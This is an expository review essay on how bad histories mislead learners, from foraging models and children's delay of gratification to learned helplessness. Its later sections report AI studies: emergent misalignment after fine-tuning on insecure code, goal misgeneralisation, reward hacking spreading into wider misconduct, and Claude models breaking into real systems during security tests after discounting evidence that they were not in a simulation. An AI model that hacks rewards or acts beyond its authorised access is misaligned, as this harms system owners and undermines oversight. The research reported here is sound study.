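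The study also includes foragers that are sometimes forced to try, by hunger or by other animals. A forager that expects this has less to gain from trying voluntarily, since it may get the information anyway. If it expects to be forced half the time but isn't, it will rest for up to 44 steps instead of 13. A forager that is resting because it is very pessimistic may also be forced to try, succeed, and rationally go back to resting, because one success is not enough to change its mind.

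### Giving up for good

If the world does not change, a learner's beliefs stay the same while it rests, so once it stops trying, it never starts again. *Adaptive behavior can produce maladaptive anxiety due to individual differences in experience* (Meacham and Bergstrom, 2016) models this with a fox that comes across burrows. The fox gains 1 if it digs up a burrow with a rabbit in it and loses 1 if the burrow holds a badger. Badgers occupy a quarter of burrows in good places and three-quarters in bad ones, and the fox initially considers both kinds of place equally likely. It has a 5% chance of dying at each step, whether or not it digs, so it can expect about twenty opportunities.

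Each badger triples the fox's odds that the place is bad, and each rabbit divides them by three. Under the best strategy, the fox keeps digging when badgers outnumber rabbits by one (it is then 75% sure the place is bad) and stops for good when they outnumber rabbits by two (90% sure).

One can work out how many foxes in good places will stop by mistake. Let x be the chance that badgers ever take a lead of one. Either the first burrow holds a badger, or it holds a rabbit and the badgers have to make up one place and then gain another:

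x = ¼ + ¾x²

The solutions are 1 and ⅓, and ⅓ is the right one where rabbits are more common. Reaching a lead of two requires advancing by one twice, so its probability is ⅓ × ⅓, or one in nine. This agrees with Meacham and Bergstrom's finding that, after twenty opportunities, 11.1% of foxes in good places wrongly believed that the place was probably bad. Only 0.2% of those in bad places made the opposite mistake, because a fox that is too hopeful keeps digging and soon learns from the badgers it finds.

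The fox is right to stop digging when badgers lead by two. If it carried on until they led by three, then, allowing for the risk of death, it would lose about 0.91 units on average in a bad place and gain about 6.97 in a good one. But at a lead of two, the chance that the place is good is only one in ten. The expected loss from carrying on is therefore 0.9 × 0.91, or 0.82, which is more than the expected gain of 0.1 × 6.97, or 0.70.

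In a more realistic version, the fox can listen at the burrow before deciding whether to dig. Badgers are much louder than rabbits in good places but only a little louder in bad ones, and the fox has to learn which kind of place it is in. Because it now learns from the sounds even when it does not dig, no mistake is permanent. A smaller imbalance remains. After twenty steps, 8.8% of foxes in good places are too cautious, and 4.5% of those in bad places are not cautious enough. Some of the overly cautious foxes have never met a badger and have only heard a misleading series of noises.

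Rothschild (1974) found the same kind of trap in economics decades earlier. *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing* tre/ats a shop's choice between two prices as a *two-armed bandit*, a gambling machine with two levers that pay out with probabilities the player does not know. It shows that a seller who follows the best strategy may never learn which price is better, and may settle permanently on the worse one.

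Suppose a seller makes a profit of 1 per sale at a low price, which 60% of customers would accept, and 2 at a high price, which 40% would accept. The expected profit per customer is 0.6 at the low price and 0.8 at the high price. If the first few customers refuse the high price, the seller may estimate that only 20% would accept it, for an expected profit of 0.4. The seller then switches to the low price and sells to 600 of the next 1,000 customers. Those sales confirm the estimate for the low price but provide no information about the high one. The fox gave up something it believed to be harmful, but this seller is earning a steady profit and has no sign that anything is wrong.

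Easley and Kiefer (1988) later studied a general version of the problem and proved that the learner's beliefs always settle down, though not always on the truth. Learning everything is optimal only in some cases. *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* (2019), a survey of the field, stresses that incomplete learning is optimal only if future rewards count for less than present ones. If they count equally and the decisions continue forever, the gain from finding a better option is unlimited, so another test is always worth running.

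Patience makes the trap rarer but doesn't remove it. If the fox's risk of death were 0.1% per step instead of 5%, it could expect about a thousand opportunities. The best strategy would then be to stop when badgers led by six, and only one fox in 729 would wrongly give up in a good place.

### The hot stove effect

This asymmetry arises even when people and organisations are not ideal planners and simply repeat what has gone well and avoid what has gone badly. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called the result the *hot stove effect*, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on a cold one either. They showed that such learning is biased against risky and unfamiliar options, even if the learner has no dislike of risk or novelty. Learning more slowly, less precisely or with a worse memory reduces the bias, but also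 makes the learner persist longer with options that really are poor.

A learner who tries an option less after bad results, without avoiding it completely, can still underestimate it. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, considers someone who tries an option twice, then ten more times if the average result was positive but only once more if it was negative. The option's true value is zero, its results follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the learner averages all the results. If the first two results average +1, the ten later ones bring the expected final average down to 2/12, or about 0.17. If the first two average −1, the single later result brings the expected final average up only to −2/3.

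Across all possible starts, the expected final estimate is −0.141, and 58.7% of learners end up with a negative estimate. With a standard deviation of 5, the expected estimate falls to −0.705, so the riskiest options are underestimated most. Denrell notes that researchers have used the effect to explain why people underestimate how trustworthy others are. Someone who trusts too readily discovers the mistake, but someone who refuses to trust never learns that the other person would have behaved well. The same mechanism can distort online reviews. If bad reviews put buyers off, fewer people write the reviews that would correct them.

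Plain averaging gives the average of a small sample as much weight as that of a large one, whereas a Bayesian learner starts from a prior and moves away from it less when the sample is small. Denrell therefore checked whether ideal Bayesian learners share the bias. Their beliefs are correct on average, but if good early results lead to larger samples, and both the prior and the results follow bell curves, most of these learners still end up with an estimate below the average of their prior.

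Meacham and Bergstrom's fox model shows how beliefs can be correct on average even when too many foxes are pessimistic. Suppose half of a large population lives in good places, and the foxes live long enough for their beliefs to settle. All the foxes in bad places stop digging, believing with probability 0.9 that their place is bad. One in nine of the foxes in good places does the same, while the rest become almost certain that their place is good. The average belief that the place is bad is then 0.5, which is correct, yet five foxes in nine believe they probably live in a bad place. The beliefs of the foxes that stopped digging are also accurate as probabilities, because nine in ten of them do live in bad places.

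### A bad outcome from a good policy

It seems unfair to say that a fox failed if it followed the best strategy and its evidence justified its belief. A person who turns down a bet at poor odds has not made a mistake just because the bet would have won. *Depression and anxiety* similarly argues that natural selection acts on a strategy for responding to every possible run of experience, so it will not remove the strategy that does best on average just because some individuals have misleading experiences.

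The objection is right about the policy. A policy is bad if another one available to the system would give better results on average across the situations it has to handle, which is the standard we used to judge shortcuts. An outcome is bad if the system acts wrongly in the situation it is actually in. A good policy can therefore have a bad outcome, as when the fox gives up in a good place.

Sometimes the policy is bad as well. Suppose nine places in ten are now good, but the foxes still start from the even odds that suited their ancestors. One in nine of those in good places will still give up. If their starting belief matched the new conditions, their best strategy would be to wait until badgers led by four before giving up, and only one in 81 of those in good places would do so. Changing the prior would therefore help the foxes on average, whereas it would have hurt them in the original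 population. *Depression and anxiety* raises a possible human case. If low mood evolved to make people drop goals that are going badly, it may now set in too early, because modern goals often take much longer to reach and involve longer periods of failure.

The "wrong environment" class is best understood as the name of a bad outcome. *Decision-Theoretic Psychiatry* traces this class of failure to the past data that the environment has supplied, which can mislead an individual whether or not its policy is good. The class therefore includes plain bad luck. On this reading, we do not judge all three classes by the same standard. We judge a shortcut by its average results, but we can tell from a single case that a history has misled someone.

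Treatment depends on whether the policy is bad or only the outcome is. If the policy is bad, it makes sense to change the prior or the learning rule for everyone who shares it. If only the outcome is bad, the individual needs evidence it will not get from its own choices. Meacham and Bergstrom observe that exposure therapy provides such evidence by having anxious people face what they fear, and that their model predicts it will work.

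Such help depends on the helper knowing more than the individual does. Forcing every fox that had given up to dig until it had met one more badger than rabbits would do harm on average, because nine in ten of those foxes were right to stop. A therapist can do better because they have good reason to think that the lift, the dog or the crowded shop is safe.

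## Evidence on bad histories in children, animals and AI models

The foragers and foxes learn correctly because the researchers built them to. To find the same failure in a real child, animal or AI model, researchers have to show that its past changed what it expects, that the expectation changed what it does, and that the past was a poor guide to its present situation. Experimenters cannot change a child's upbringing, but they can give two groups of children different experiences in the ten minutes before a test.

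### Broken promises and the marshmallow test

In the marshmallow test, an adult leaves a child alone with one marshmallow and promises a second if the first is still there when the adult returns. Waiting makes sense only if the second marshmallow is likely to arrive. *Rational snacking* (Kidd, Palmeri and Aslin, 2013) says that for a child used to theft and broken promises, "the only guaranteed treats are the ones you have already swallowed". Many psychologists had instead taken a short wait as a sign of weak self-control, partly because children who waited longer later got better exam results and abused drugs less.

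The experiment began with an art project for 28 children aged three to five. A researcher offered each child some worn crayons, or a much better set of art supplies if the child could wait. After two and a half minutes, she brought the new supplies to half the children and told the other half that she had made a mistake and there were none. She then kept or broke a similar promise about stickers. The crayon jar was deliberately hard to open, so every child waited both times and saw whether she kept her promises.

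The marshmallow test came immediately afterward, with a limit of 15 minutes. The 14 children whose researcher had kept her promises waited 12 minutes and 2 seconds on average, and nine of them waited the full 15 minutes. The other 14 waited 3 minutes and 2 seconds on average, and only one waited the full time. The groups did not differ noticeably in how much they smiled or fidgeted, so a bad mood probably doesn't explain the difference in waiting times.

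A calculation shows how two broken promises could matter so much. Suppose a child knows nothing about a stranger and considers every rate of promise-keeping from 0 to 100% equally likely. After the stranger has kept k promises out of n, Bayes' rule gives a probability of (k + 1)/(n + 2) that the stranger will keep the next one. That is 3/4 after two kept promises and 1/4 after two broken ones. If waiting is as unpleasant as losing half a marshmallow, the child should wait after two kept promises but eat the marshmallow after two broken ones.

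The same formula predicts that two broken promises matter much less when they come from someone familiar. A parent who has kept 18 out of 20 promises and then breaks two still has a probability of 19/24, or 0.79, of keeping the next. Kidd made a similar point in the University of Rochester's *Delaying Gratification Depends as Much on Nurture as on Nature*, warning parents not to draw conclusions from a marshmallow test at home, because children already have strong expectations of the people who love them.

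A larger study found a smaller effect in the same direction. Pesch and Koenig (2018), in *Varieties of trust in preschoolers' learning and practical decisions*, gave 75 three- and four-year-olds a similar art project and test. The 25 children whose adult kept her promises waited 734 seconds on average, close to the 722 seconds in the earlier study. Another 25 had an adult who said she wanted them to have the best supplies but came back with nothing. They waited 535 seconds, nearly three times as long as the children in the earlier study whose adult broke her promises. The gap between kept and broken promises was therefore 199 seconds, compared with 541 in the earlier study. With groups this small, some of the difference between the studies may be chance, and the adult's stated good intentions may also have softened the disappointment.

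The adult told the remaining 25 children that she was keeping the best supplies for herself, then brought them a new set anyway. These children waited only 394 seconds, although they had received more than the children whose adult came back with nothing. If the difference between these two groups is real, children took account of what the adult seemed to want as well as past rewards. Pesch and Koenig compared each of the two groups with the promise-keeping group, but did not report comparing them with each other.

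Children shared fewer coins with an adult who had not done what she said she would, but they were about as likely as the other children to ask her where an object was hidden and to believe her answer. Pesch and Koenig suggest that trusting someone's promise differs from trusting their information. However, children in all three groups chose between informants at about chance level, so the test of trust in information may not have been sensitive enough to detect a difference.

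Expectations can affect waiting even without a history of broken promises. Koomen, Waddington and colleagues (2025) told 66 five- and six-year-olds on a video call that they would get a second treat only if both they and another child waited (*Does promising facilitate children's delay of gratification in interdependent contexts?*). The other child, actually a recording, either promised not to eat his cookie or said he thought he would eat it. Participants waited an average of 403 seconds after the promise and 229 after the warning, out of a maximum of 600. The promise may also have made them feel obliged to do their part, so expectation might not explain the whole difference.

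Kidd's experiment and Pesch and Koenig's are good evidence that recent experience changes how long children wait, because the groups differed only by chance before the art project. They are much weaker evidence about upbringing. In both, the adult who broke the promises also ran the marshmallow test, and nobody checked whether the children would distrust a different adult or still distrust this one a week later. The child in Schulz and Dayan's example stays impulsive for years after moving to a stable home, which would require a far more general and lasting expectation than either experiment showed. Kidd and colleagues cite evidence that children with absent fathers more often choose a small reward now over a larger one later, but such families differ in many other ways. Kidd and colleagues also stress that their results do not make self-control irrelevant.

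### Abilities that fit a harsh childhood

A child who takes rewards at once in an unstable home is making a good choice, just as the pessimistic forager's low expectations were correct in its native region. Willem Frankenhuis, Daniel Nettle and others have argued that researchers too readily treat the effects of a harsh childhood as damage, when some may be adaptations to it. *The Hidden Talents Approach* (2020) accepts that people living in adversity tend to score lower on many mental tests, but proposes that adversity can also improve particular abilities.

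Paone, Davis and Cohen (2026), in *Modality Matters*, tested this in 357 children aged six to ten from two parts of the Naples area. Scampia has high unemployment and a long history of violence between criminal clans, and Pozzuoli is a mostly middle-class coastal town. The researchers predicted that the Scampia children would be worse at remembering digits and shapes but better with unfamiliar faces. The Scampia children did better with faces, as predicted, but they did about as well as the Pozzuoli children with digits and shapes. Residents of Scampia told the researchers that they have to keep track of who belongs to which clan, which would make a good memory for people useful. But the children were not randomly assigned to the two communities, so something else about Scampia and Pozzuoli may explain the difference.

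Other results are mixed. In *Linking deprivation in early childhood with academic performance in middle adolescence*, a study of 201 mothers and children in the northeastern United States, deprivation at age two predicted worse visual problem-solving at age four but better problem-solving for rewards. In *Lifetime stressor exposure, executive functioning, and internalizing symptoms during emerging adulthood*, young adults with more childhood adversity performed better on tests of mental control, contrary to the researchers' prediction. But most of them were university students, and people harmed more by adversity may never have reached university. *Inconclusive evidence for associations between adverse experiences in adulthood and working memory* reports differences that could not be distinguished from zero but were too large to dismiss.

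These studies measured abilities, so they provide little evidence about whether people from harsh backgrounds have accurate expectations. The adaptation view is also consistent with the idea that people can learn from the wrong environment. A response that fits harsh surroundings is a failure only where the surroundings are different, as they may be in a test designed around a safe, predictable life.

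### Learned helplessness and its reversal

For decades, learned helplessness was the standard example of animals misled by their past. Baratta, Seligman and Maier (2023) recount in *From helplessness to controllability* how researchers at the University of Pennsylvania discovered it by accident in the 1960s. The researchers gave dogs 64 unavoidable shocks, each paired with a tone. When they later put the dogs in a different box, where jumping a low barrier would end the shock, most never learned to jump.

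Martin Seligman and Steven Maier then separated the effect of the shocks from the effect of having no control over them. One group of dogs could end each shock by pressing a panel. Each dog in a second group received the same shocks as a partner in the first, but could not affect them. A third group received no shocks. Only the dogs without control later failed to escape. Seligman and Maier proposed that an animal compares how likely a shock is to end if the animal acts and if it does not. If the two probabilities are equal, the animal learns that its actions make no difference, and expects the same in future. On this theory, the dogs had correctly learned that they could not stop the first shocks, and wrongly expected the same when escape was possible.

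Quentin Huys and Peter Dayan turned the theory into mathematics in *A Bayesian Formulation of Behavioral Control* (2009), which treats beliefs about control as part of the prior. An earlier version, the 2008 model in which a helpless person expects actions to have unpredictable results, uses a simple formula. Suppose someone has played a slot machine N times and seen a particular score N(r) times. The probability of getting that score next is

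P(r) = [α × B(r) + N(r)] / (α + N)

B(r) is the probability of a score of r on an untried machine, and α measures how unpredictable the person expects each machine to be. Suppose the person considers scores from 0 to 9 equally likely, and a new machine gives a score of 8. A person who expects a lot of control, with α = 0.25, expects 7.3 from the next play of that machine. A person who expects little control, with α = 9, expects only 4.85, barely more than the 4.5 they expect from an untried machine. The second person has little reason to explore, because they expect that a machine that scores well once is unlikely to do so again.

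Huys and colleagues tested this with 15 depressed and 17 healthy people, who made eight choices among slot machines in each of 100 imaginary casino rooms. The machines were erratic in the first 50 rooms and mostly reliable in the rest. People who scored higher on a hopelessness questionnaire chose as if they expected less control, and the link was stronger in the second half, when they had more control. The healthy participants could win money based on their scores, but the researchers felt it would be unethical to pay the patients. Since the patients tended to score higher on hopelessness, the difference in payment may have contributed to the result.

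In 2016 Maier and Seligman reversed their original theory, concluding that passivity is the unlearned reaction to prolonged shock and that animals instead learn that they have control. According to Baratta and colleagues, any prolonged shock strongly activates a group of brainstem cells that release serotonin, which increases fear and suppresses escape. If a male rat can stop the shocks by turning a wheel, part of its prefrontal cortex detects this and inhibits those cells.

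Several experiments support the reversal. When researchers silenced the prefrontal area with a drug, rats still learned to end the shocks by turning the wheel, and did so as quickly as before, but they later behaved like rats that had had no control. When researchers activated the area during inescapable shocks, the rats later escaped normally. Activating the serotonin cells with a drug made rats passive without any shock. The new theory also explains why helplessness usually wears off within two or three days, since the cells stay oversensitive for only about that long.

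If this is right, the helpless rat is a poor example of correct learning from a bad history. It fails to escape because the shocks have put its brain into a temporary state, and it need not have formed any belief about its actions. A Bayesian could still say that rats inherit a low expectation of control under prolonged shock, and that turning the wheel gives them evidence against it. But the rats whose prefrontal cortex researchers activated had no such evidence, so on this account the stimulation must have acted as false evidence of control.

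The learning that lasts comes from having control. Male rats that could stop shocks at 35 days old were protected against the effects of inescapable shocks 56 days later. This earlier experience helped them even though it did not match the later shocks, so a mismatch between past and present is not always harmful.

Female rats turn the wheel as well as males do, but having control does not protect them. They seem to learn the response as a habit, using brain circuits that do not track whether an action causes its result. Blocking one type of dopamine receptor in the prefrontal cortex shifted them away from these circuits, and control then protected them too.

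Some psychologists still see helplessness as learned. *Is Learned Helplessness Learned* (2021) proposes experiments in which subjects first learn that they have control and then lose it, to show the role of thought in human helplessness. *Learned helplessness and learned controllability*, a more recent review, still describes animals as learning from failed attempts that effort is useless. The strongest evidence for the opposite view comes from rats, and people can also conclude from memory, or from what others tell them, that nothing they do will help.

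### Chicks that chased their food away

An animal can also carry expectations, or something like them, from the past of its species. In *An approach through the looking-glass*, Hershberger (1986) tested 40 hungry chicks in a narrow alley with the retreating food cup. For half the chicks, the cup moved in the same direction as the chick but twice as far, so a chick 8 cm away could reach the food only by walking 8 cm in the opposite direction. For the other half, the cup moved half as far as the chick, so they could reach it by walking towards it for longer than usual.

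Each chick had ten trials a day for ten days. When the cup moved half as far as the chick, the chicks reached it in 94% of trials if their whole visible surroundings moved with it, and in 99% if it moved alone. When it moved twice as far, they reached it in 22% and 35% of trials, respectively. On the last day, Hershberger switched off the apparatus, and all the groups succeeded at least 96% of the time. The chicks were therefore able and willing to walk to food, but most had not learned to walk away from it reliably even after 100 trials.

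Other evidence suggests that chicks do not have to learn to approach food. In *Autoshaping of initial feeding and drinking reactions in newly hatched chicks*, Woodruff and Starr (1978) force-fed chicks from hatching, so the birds never had the chance to approach or peck at food. The chicks still approached and pecked at a lit key that signalled food, but not at one that signalled sand.

This built-in tendency is a prior only in a loose sense. A Bayesian learner that gave any probability to food that runs away would have learned to expect this well before the hundredth trial. Hershberger proposed an explanation that doesn't involve beliefs. A chick acts to make the image of the food grow larger, and its legs automatically correct any difference between what it sees and what it wants to see. In the reversed alley, each correction makes the difference bigger.

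One chick got round the problem by keeping its eyes off the cup, sidestepping along the alley while facing the wall, and lowering its head to eat when a strip of shiny tape above the cup came into view. It succeeded in 54 of its last 60 trials. The chick had learned to avoid the sight that set off the chase, but it still had the tendency to chase food, since it chased the cup away when it lowered its head too early.

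### When training data differ from the world

Machine learning researchers use the term *dataset shift* for a difference between the data a system learned from and the data it is used on. Sometimes only the base rates change, and the system's error is literally a wrong prior. Suppose a program learns to read scans from equal numbers of sick and healthy patients, and a certain shadow appears in 90% of the sick and 10% of the healthy. The program correctly learns that a patient with the shadow has a 90% chance of being sick. A hospital then uses it to screen the general public, of whom 1% are sick. Healthy people with the shadow now outnumber sick people with it by 11 to 1, so the true chance is about 8%. Replacing the prior of 0.5 with 0.01 would fully correct the program's estimates.

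A shift can also reveal that a system relied on a clue that worked only in its training data. In a well-known story, which Schulz and Dayan warn may be apocryphal, researchers in the 1960s trained a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks in photographs. The photographs with tanks were all taken on cloudy days and those without on sunny days, so the network learned to recognise the weather. Whether or not this happened, such faults are hard to catch, because a network that judged only the weather would score 100% on unused photographs from the same collection. It would score 50% on new ones in which half the scenes had tanks and the weather was unrelated to them. Changing the base rate of tanks would not help. The network would need photographs of tanks in sunshine and of empty forests under cloud. The software that mistook any sentence with an extra word for a negation had the same kind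 of fault, which is documented in a published analysis.

### Narrow training that changes a language model broadly

Developers first train a language model on a very large collection of text, then adjust it by training it further on a smaller set of examples, which is called *fine-tuning*. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning on a narrow task, which developers expect to affect mainly that task, can also change a model's behaviour on unrelated subjects. They called this *emergent misalignment*. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) summarises their experiment. They fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws, and it began to praise dictators and recommend crimes in answer to questions unrelated to code. It gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions selected by the researchers, and 6% of the time on a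 set of 48 fixed in advance.

A comparison experiment presented the same flawed code as material for a security course. Fine-tuning on these examples caused far less misalignment, so the code alone cannot explain the change. The context also mattered, and it suggests that the author is a teacher who provides flawed code on request and means no harm, rather than someone who inserts flaws without saying so and may mean harm.

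One explanation is that the model treats its training examples as evidence about the kind of author it should imitate. Suppose it starts with a 1% probability that the author is malicious, and a malicious author is ten times as likely as a well-meaning one to supply flawed code without a warning. Two such examples would multiply the odds by 100 and raise the probability to about 50%. If the examples came from a security course, both kinds of author would be equally likely to supply the code, and the probability would stay at 1%. If the model uses the same estimate of the author for every subject, training on flawed code will also affect its answers about politics.

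The rival explanation is that training strengthens whatever internal features help with the narrow task, and some of those features also influence other behaviour, without the model inferring anything about an author. The 2026 study examined the model's *activations*, the numbers a network computes as it processes text. It found a small set of patterns, already present before fine-tuning, that seemed to represent a character or persona. Blocking the core of this set during fine-tuning prevented the broad misalignment, and adding it to the original model produced misalignment without any fine-tuning. This is good evidence that fine-tuning brings out a character the model could already represent. The result fits the idea of an inferred author, but it does not show that the model weighs evidence as Bayes' rule requires.

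The misalignment rates are a reason to doubt a literal Bayesian reading. If each example multiplied the odds of a malicious author by ten, 6,000 examples would raise the probability to practically 1, yet most of the model's answers were still acceptable. The model might instead have inferred that the author was malicious only about code, or only some of the time. But that explanation is flexible enough to fit almost any rate, so it would be convincing only if it predicted the rate in advance.

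Training on risky financial advice can have the same effect as training on flawed code. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes fine-tuning Meta's Llama-3.3-70B on such advice, which raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7% and lowered its score on an honesty test from 56.3% to 46.2%. The researchers then took a pattern of activations associated with honesty from the original model and added it to the fine-tuned one. Depending on the method, this reduced the misalignment rate to 24.2% or 20.8% and raised the honesty score to 79.4% or 74.6%, well above the original model's score. The fine-tuned model had therefore kept a usable internal representation of honesty, although it behaved less honestly.

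Researchers also use "prior" more loosely, for whatever a model was like before fine-tuning. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) recorded a model's activations as it read the test questions before any narrow training. These activations partly predicted how well aligned its answers to particular questions would be after the training. This shows that the effect of narrow training depends on what the model had already learned. But the "prior" here is the whole state of a network, and nobody has shown that it can be separated into probabilities like those the forager assigns to good and bad seasons.

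A single misalignment rate is also weak evidence of what a model has learned. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) introduces EMERGE, a test that measures eight kinds of misaligned behaviour in models before and after fine-tuning, with models fine-tuned on harmless data as controls. It counts bad behaviour only when both the question and the answer fall outside the subject of the training. A model trained on reckless financial advice would not count as emergently misaligned merely for giving such advice in a conversation about holidays. Models with nearly identical overall rates differed substantially in which of the eight behaviours they showed, so they may have learned quite different things from their training.

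## How the three failures cause, hide and offset one another

A fault in one part of a decision-making system can cause a fault in another. Experience in a bad environment can leave the system with the wrong objective, which can then distort what it learns next. Two faults can also offset each other, so that repairing only one makes the system's choices worse.

### How a bad environment instils a wrong objective

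Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a neural network to play CoinRun, a simple video game. The player starts at the left of a level and dodges enemies and obstacles. The only reward is 10 points for reaching a coin, which was at the far right in every training level. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the network still dodged the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

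They call this *goal misgeneralisation*. The system keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them for a goal other than the intended one. Under their formal definition, a system misgeneralises if it scores badly in the new environment and its movements are better explained by the pursuit of some goal than by a mechanical routine. In a small grid world where they could compute both explanations, a path to the goal's old location had a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed, compared with 0.07 for the path of a player that had memorised its moves and got stuck when it started somewhere new.

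The reward was always correct, since the network earned it for coins and nothing else. But "reach the coin" and "reach the end" earned the same points in every training level, so the scores did not favour either goal, and the network apparently learned the easier one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes this from misspecification, where developers or users set a goal that is itself a poor proxy for what they want. In its example, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that they were right without making them right more often.

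Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. If a player that ignores the coin still bumps into it in half of those levels, it averages 9.9 points instead of 10. This small loss pushes training toward players that seek the coin.

A little variety in training is not always enough. Langosco and colleagues also trained a simulated mouse to find cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze. When they let the cheese vary within a region around that corner, the mouse kept relying on location until the region was quite large. In another game, the player was rewarded for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. After training in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, the player collected every key it could find, even in mazes where half the keys were useless.

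*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) seeks a remedy in the choice of training levels. Minimax regret training minimizes the worst shortfall on any level rather than maximizing the average score. The player that ignores the coin falls short by only 0.1 points on average, but by the full 10 points on a level where it misses the coin. Training to reduce the worst shortfall therefore concentrates on the rare levels where the two goals call for different actions.

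The result of the replacement test depends on when it starts. Giving the network the right goal would fix its behaviour once training is over, while more varied levels would have fixed it at the start of training.

A trained system may also not have a single learned goal. Langosco and colleagues used a training method with one component that chooses moves and another that estimates how promising each position is. The estimates were highest near the wall at the end of the level, and the coin made no noticeable difference to them. But when the researchers let the player pass through the wall, it kept running right all 114 times it reached the wall. Apparently, the component that estimates positions had learned to value the wall, while the component that chooses moves had learned to go right.

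### How cheating in training spreads

A wrong objective can in turn create a bad history. In reinforcement learning, a model's experience consists of its own attempts and the scores they earned. If the scoring has loopholes, that experience fills up with rewarded cheating, and what the model learns from it may generalize well beyond the task.

A 2025 Anthropic study led by Monte MacDiarmid examined this. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2026) summarises the study's main result, which was that reward hacking in the company's real training environments caused wider misconduct, both on safety tests and in realistic work as an agent. More varied safety training helped, as did *inoculation prompting*, which means telling the model during training that exploiting the loophole is acceptable there.

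The context makes the bad output weak evidence of bad character, as in the comparison where flawed code came from a security course. Inoculation prompting worked, which suggests that the spread depends on what cheating implies about the model, not just on practice at cheating. However, Eshuijs and colleagues point out that the study used closed models and reported few training details, which makes it hard to reproduce or apply to other models.

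Experiments by Eshuijs and colleagues show how a model's earlier training can limit the damage from a faulty reward. They trained 11 open models to please simulated users, half of whom wanted encouragement for bad ideas, such as taking up smoking to stay thin. The models learned only from answers they had generated themselves, about 3,000 in each run. A model that gives such encouragement once in a thousand answers would produce about three examples, so the reward would have little to reinforce. This protection disappeared when models learned from answers they had not generated.

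An objective may also affect how a model interprets evidence. In September 2026, Anthropic assessed several incidents in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems during security tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, and they discounted evidence to the contrary. Anthropic found no single root cause. Such biased reasoning had become less common in its newer models, and it suspects that changes to the training environments explain this. Training may have rewarded completing tasks so strongly that the models favoured interpretations that let them carry on. If so, a flaw in the training history produced a flawed objective, which then biased inference.

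### Shortcuts tuned to past questions

People sometimes give too little weight to prior probabilities (*base-rate neglect*) and sometimes too little to new evidence (*conservatism*). A fixed bias could not easily explain both errors. Dasgupta, Schulz and colleagues (2020), in *A theory of learning to infer*, trace them to amortised inference, a learned shortcut that goes from a question to an answer in one step. They propose that the brain tunes this shortcut to maximise its average accuracy over the questions it meets. Because the shortcut has limited capacity, it is more accurate for common questions than for rare ones.

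Suppose a forager has always lived where good and bad seasons are equally common. There, it can ignore the prior, put the probability of a good season at 0.8 after a single success, and be right. If it moves to a region where only one season in ten is good, the right answer after a success is 0.31, but it still answers 0.8.

A second forager grew up where the chance of a good season varied widely from valley to valley, but each attempt depended so much on luck that its result was almost no evidence about the season. The forager learned to rely on the prior and ignore the results. In the new region, it answers 0.1 after a success, which is too low. Both animals learned a shortcut that worked well at home, and their errors now go in opposite directions.

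Dasgupta and colleagues report that they could control both kinds of error in an experiment by changing the mix of questions people were asked. This is better evidence for their theory than the errors alone, since many theories can explain a single bias after the fact. Dasgupta (2019), in *Algorithmic approaches to ecological rationality in humans and machines*, argues more generally that reusing past computations saves effort but leads to errors when a new question is unlike the old ones.

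Like the CoinRun player, the foragers had encountered few or no cases in which the simple rule and the correct one gave different answers. Exact inference would correct the foragers' answers, but so would practice on a more representative set of questions. Such practice is often the only fix available to a system that lacks the computation for exact inference.

### Two errors that cancel

When two faults offset each other, correcting only one can do harm. Suppose the season is good, but a forager gives this a probability of only 0.3, and so puts its chance of success at 0.38. If it overvalues success, scoring it at 3 instead of 1, trying seems worth 0.38 × 3 − 0.62 = 0.52, so the animal goes out and feeds well despite its low prior. If someone corrects its objective but not its prior, trying seems worth 0.38 − 0.62 = −0.24, and it stays at home.

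| Prior for a good season | Success scored at 3 | Success scored at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.52, tries | −0.24, rests |
| 0.9 | 1.96, tries | 0.48, tries |

The order of repairs therefore matters. If the prior of 0.9 suits the region, correcting the prior first keeps the forager feeding at every stage, while correcting the objective first makes it stop feeding. Someone who watched the forager only in good seasons would have no reason to suspect either fault.

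The faults do not always cancel. A forager that scores success at 3 will try whenever it thinks the probability of a good season is above about 0.08, although the correct threshold is 0.5. In a bad season, it gives up only after two failures in a row, and it loses 0.6 on average with each attempt. With the same prior and the correct objective, it would have stayed at home and lost nothing.

Economists know a general version of this problem as the theorem of the second best, which Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster published in 1956. If one of the conditions for the best outcome can't be met, it is generally no longer best to meet all the others. In a standard example, a monopoly that pollutes a river charges too much and so produces too little, which also limits the pollution. Breaking up the monopoly without controlling the pollution may leave people worse off.

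The theorem implies only that the best setting for one part of a system can depend on faults in the others, not that a second error usually helps. If the forager had scored success at 1.5, it would still have stayed at home, and undervaluing success would have made matters worse.

### Limited agents that need a different goal

Designers can use this dependence deliberately. In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) asked whether an artificial agent should have the same goal as its designer. They simulated a bird in a small grid with three dead-end corridors. A worm lay at the end of one corridor, and whenever the bird ate it, a new worm appeared at the end of one of the other two. The designer wanted the bird to eat as many worms as possible.

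The bird planned by looking a fixed number of steps ahead, and from some positions the nearest reward was eight steps away. A bird that looked ahead only four steps would often see no difference between its options and choose at random. The researchers therefore gave it a second source of reward for doing things it had not done recently:

reward for novelty = 1 − 1/(steps since it last took this action in this place)

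The bird earned no novelty reward for an action it had just taken in that place, and 0.9 for one it had last taken there ten steps earlier. A search then found the mix of food and novelty rewards that led the bird to eat the most worms. The best mix did at least as well as a reward for food alone at every planning depth. In some cases, it helped the bird at least as much as two extra steps of planning, but it made no difference to a bird that did not plan at all or to one that could look eight steps ahead.

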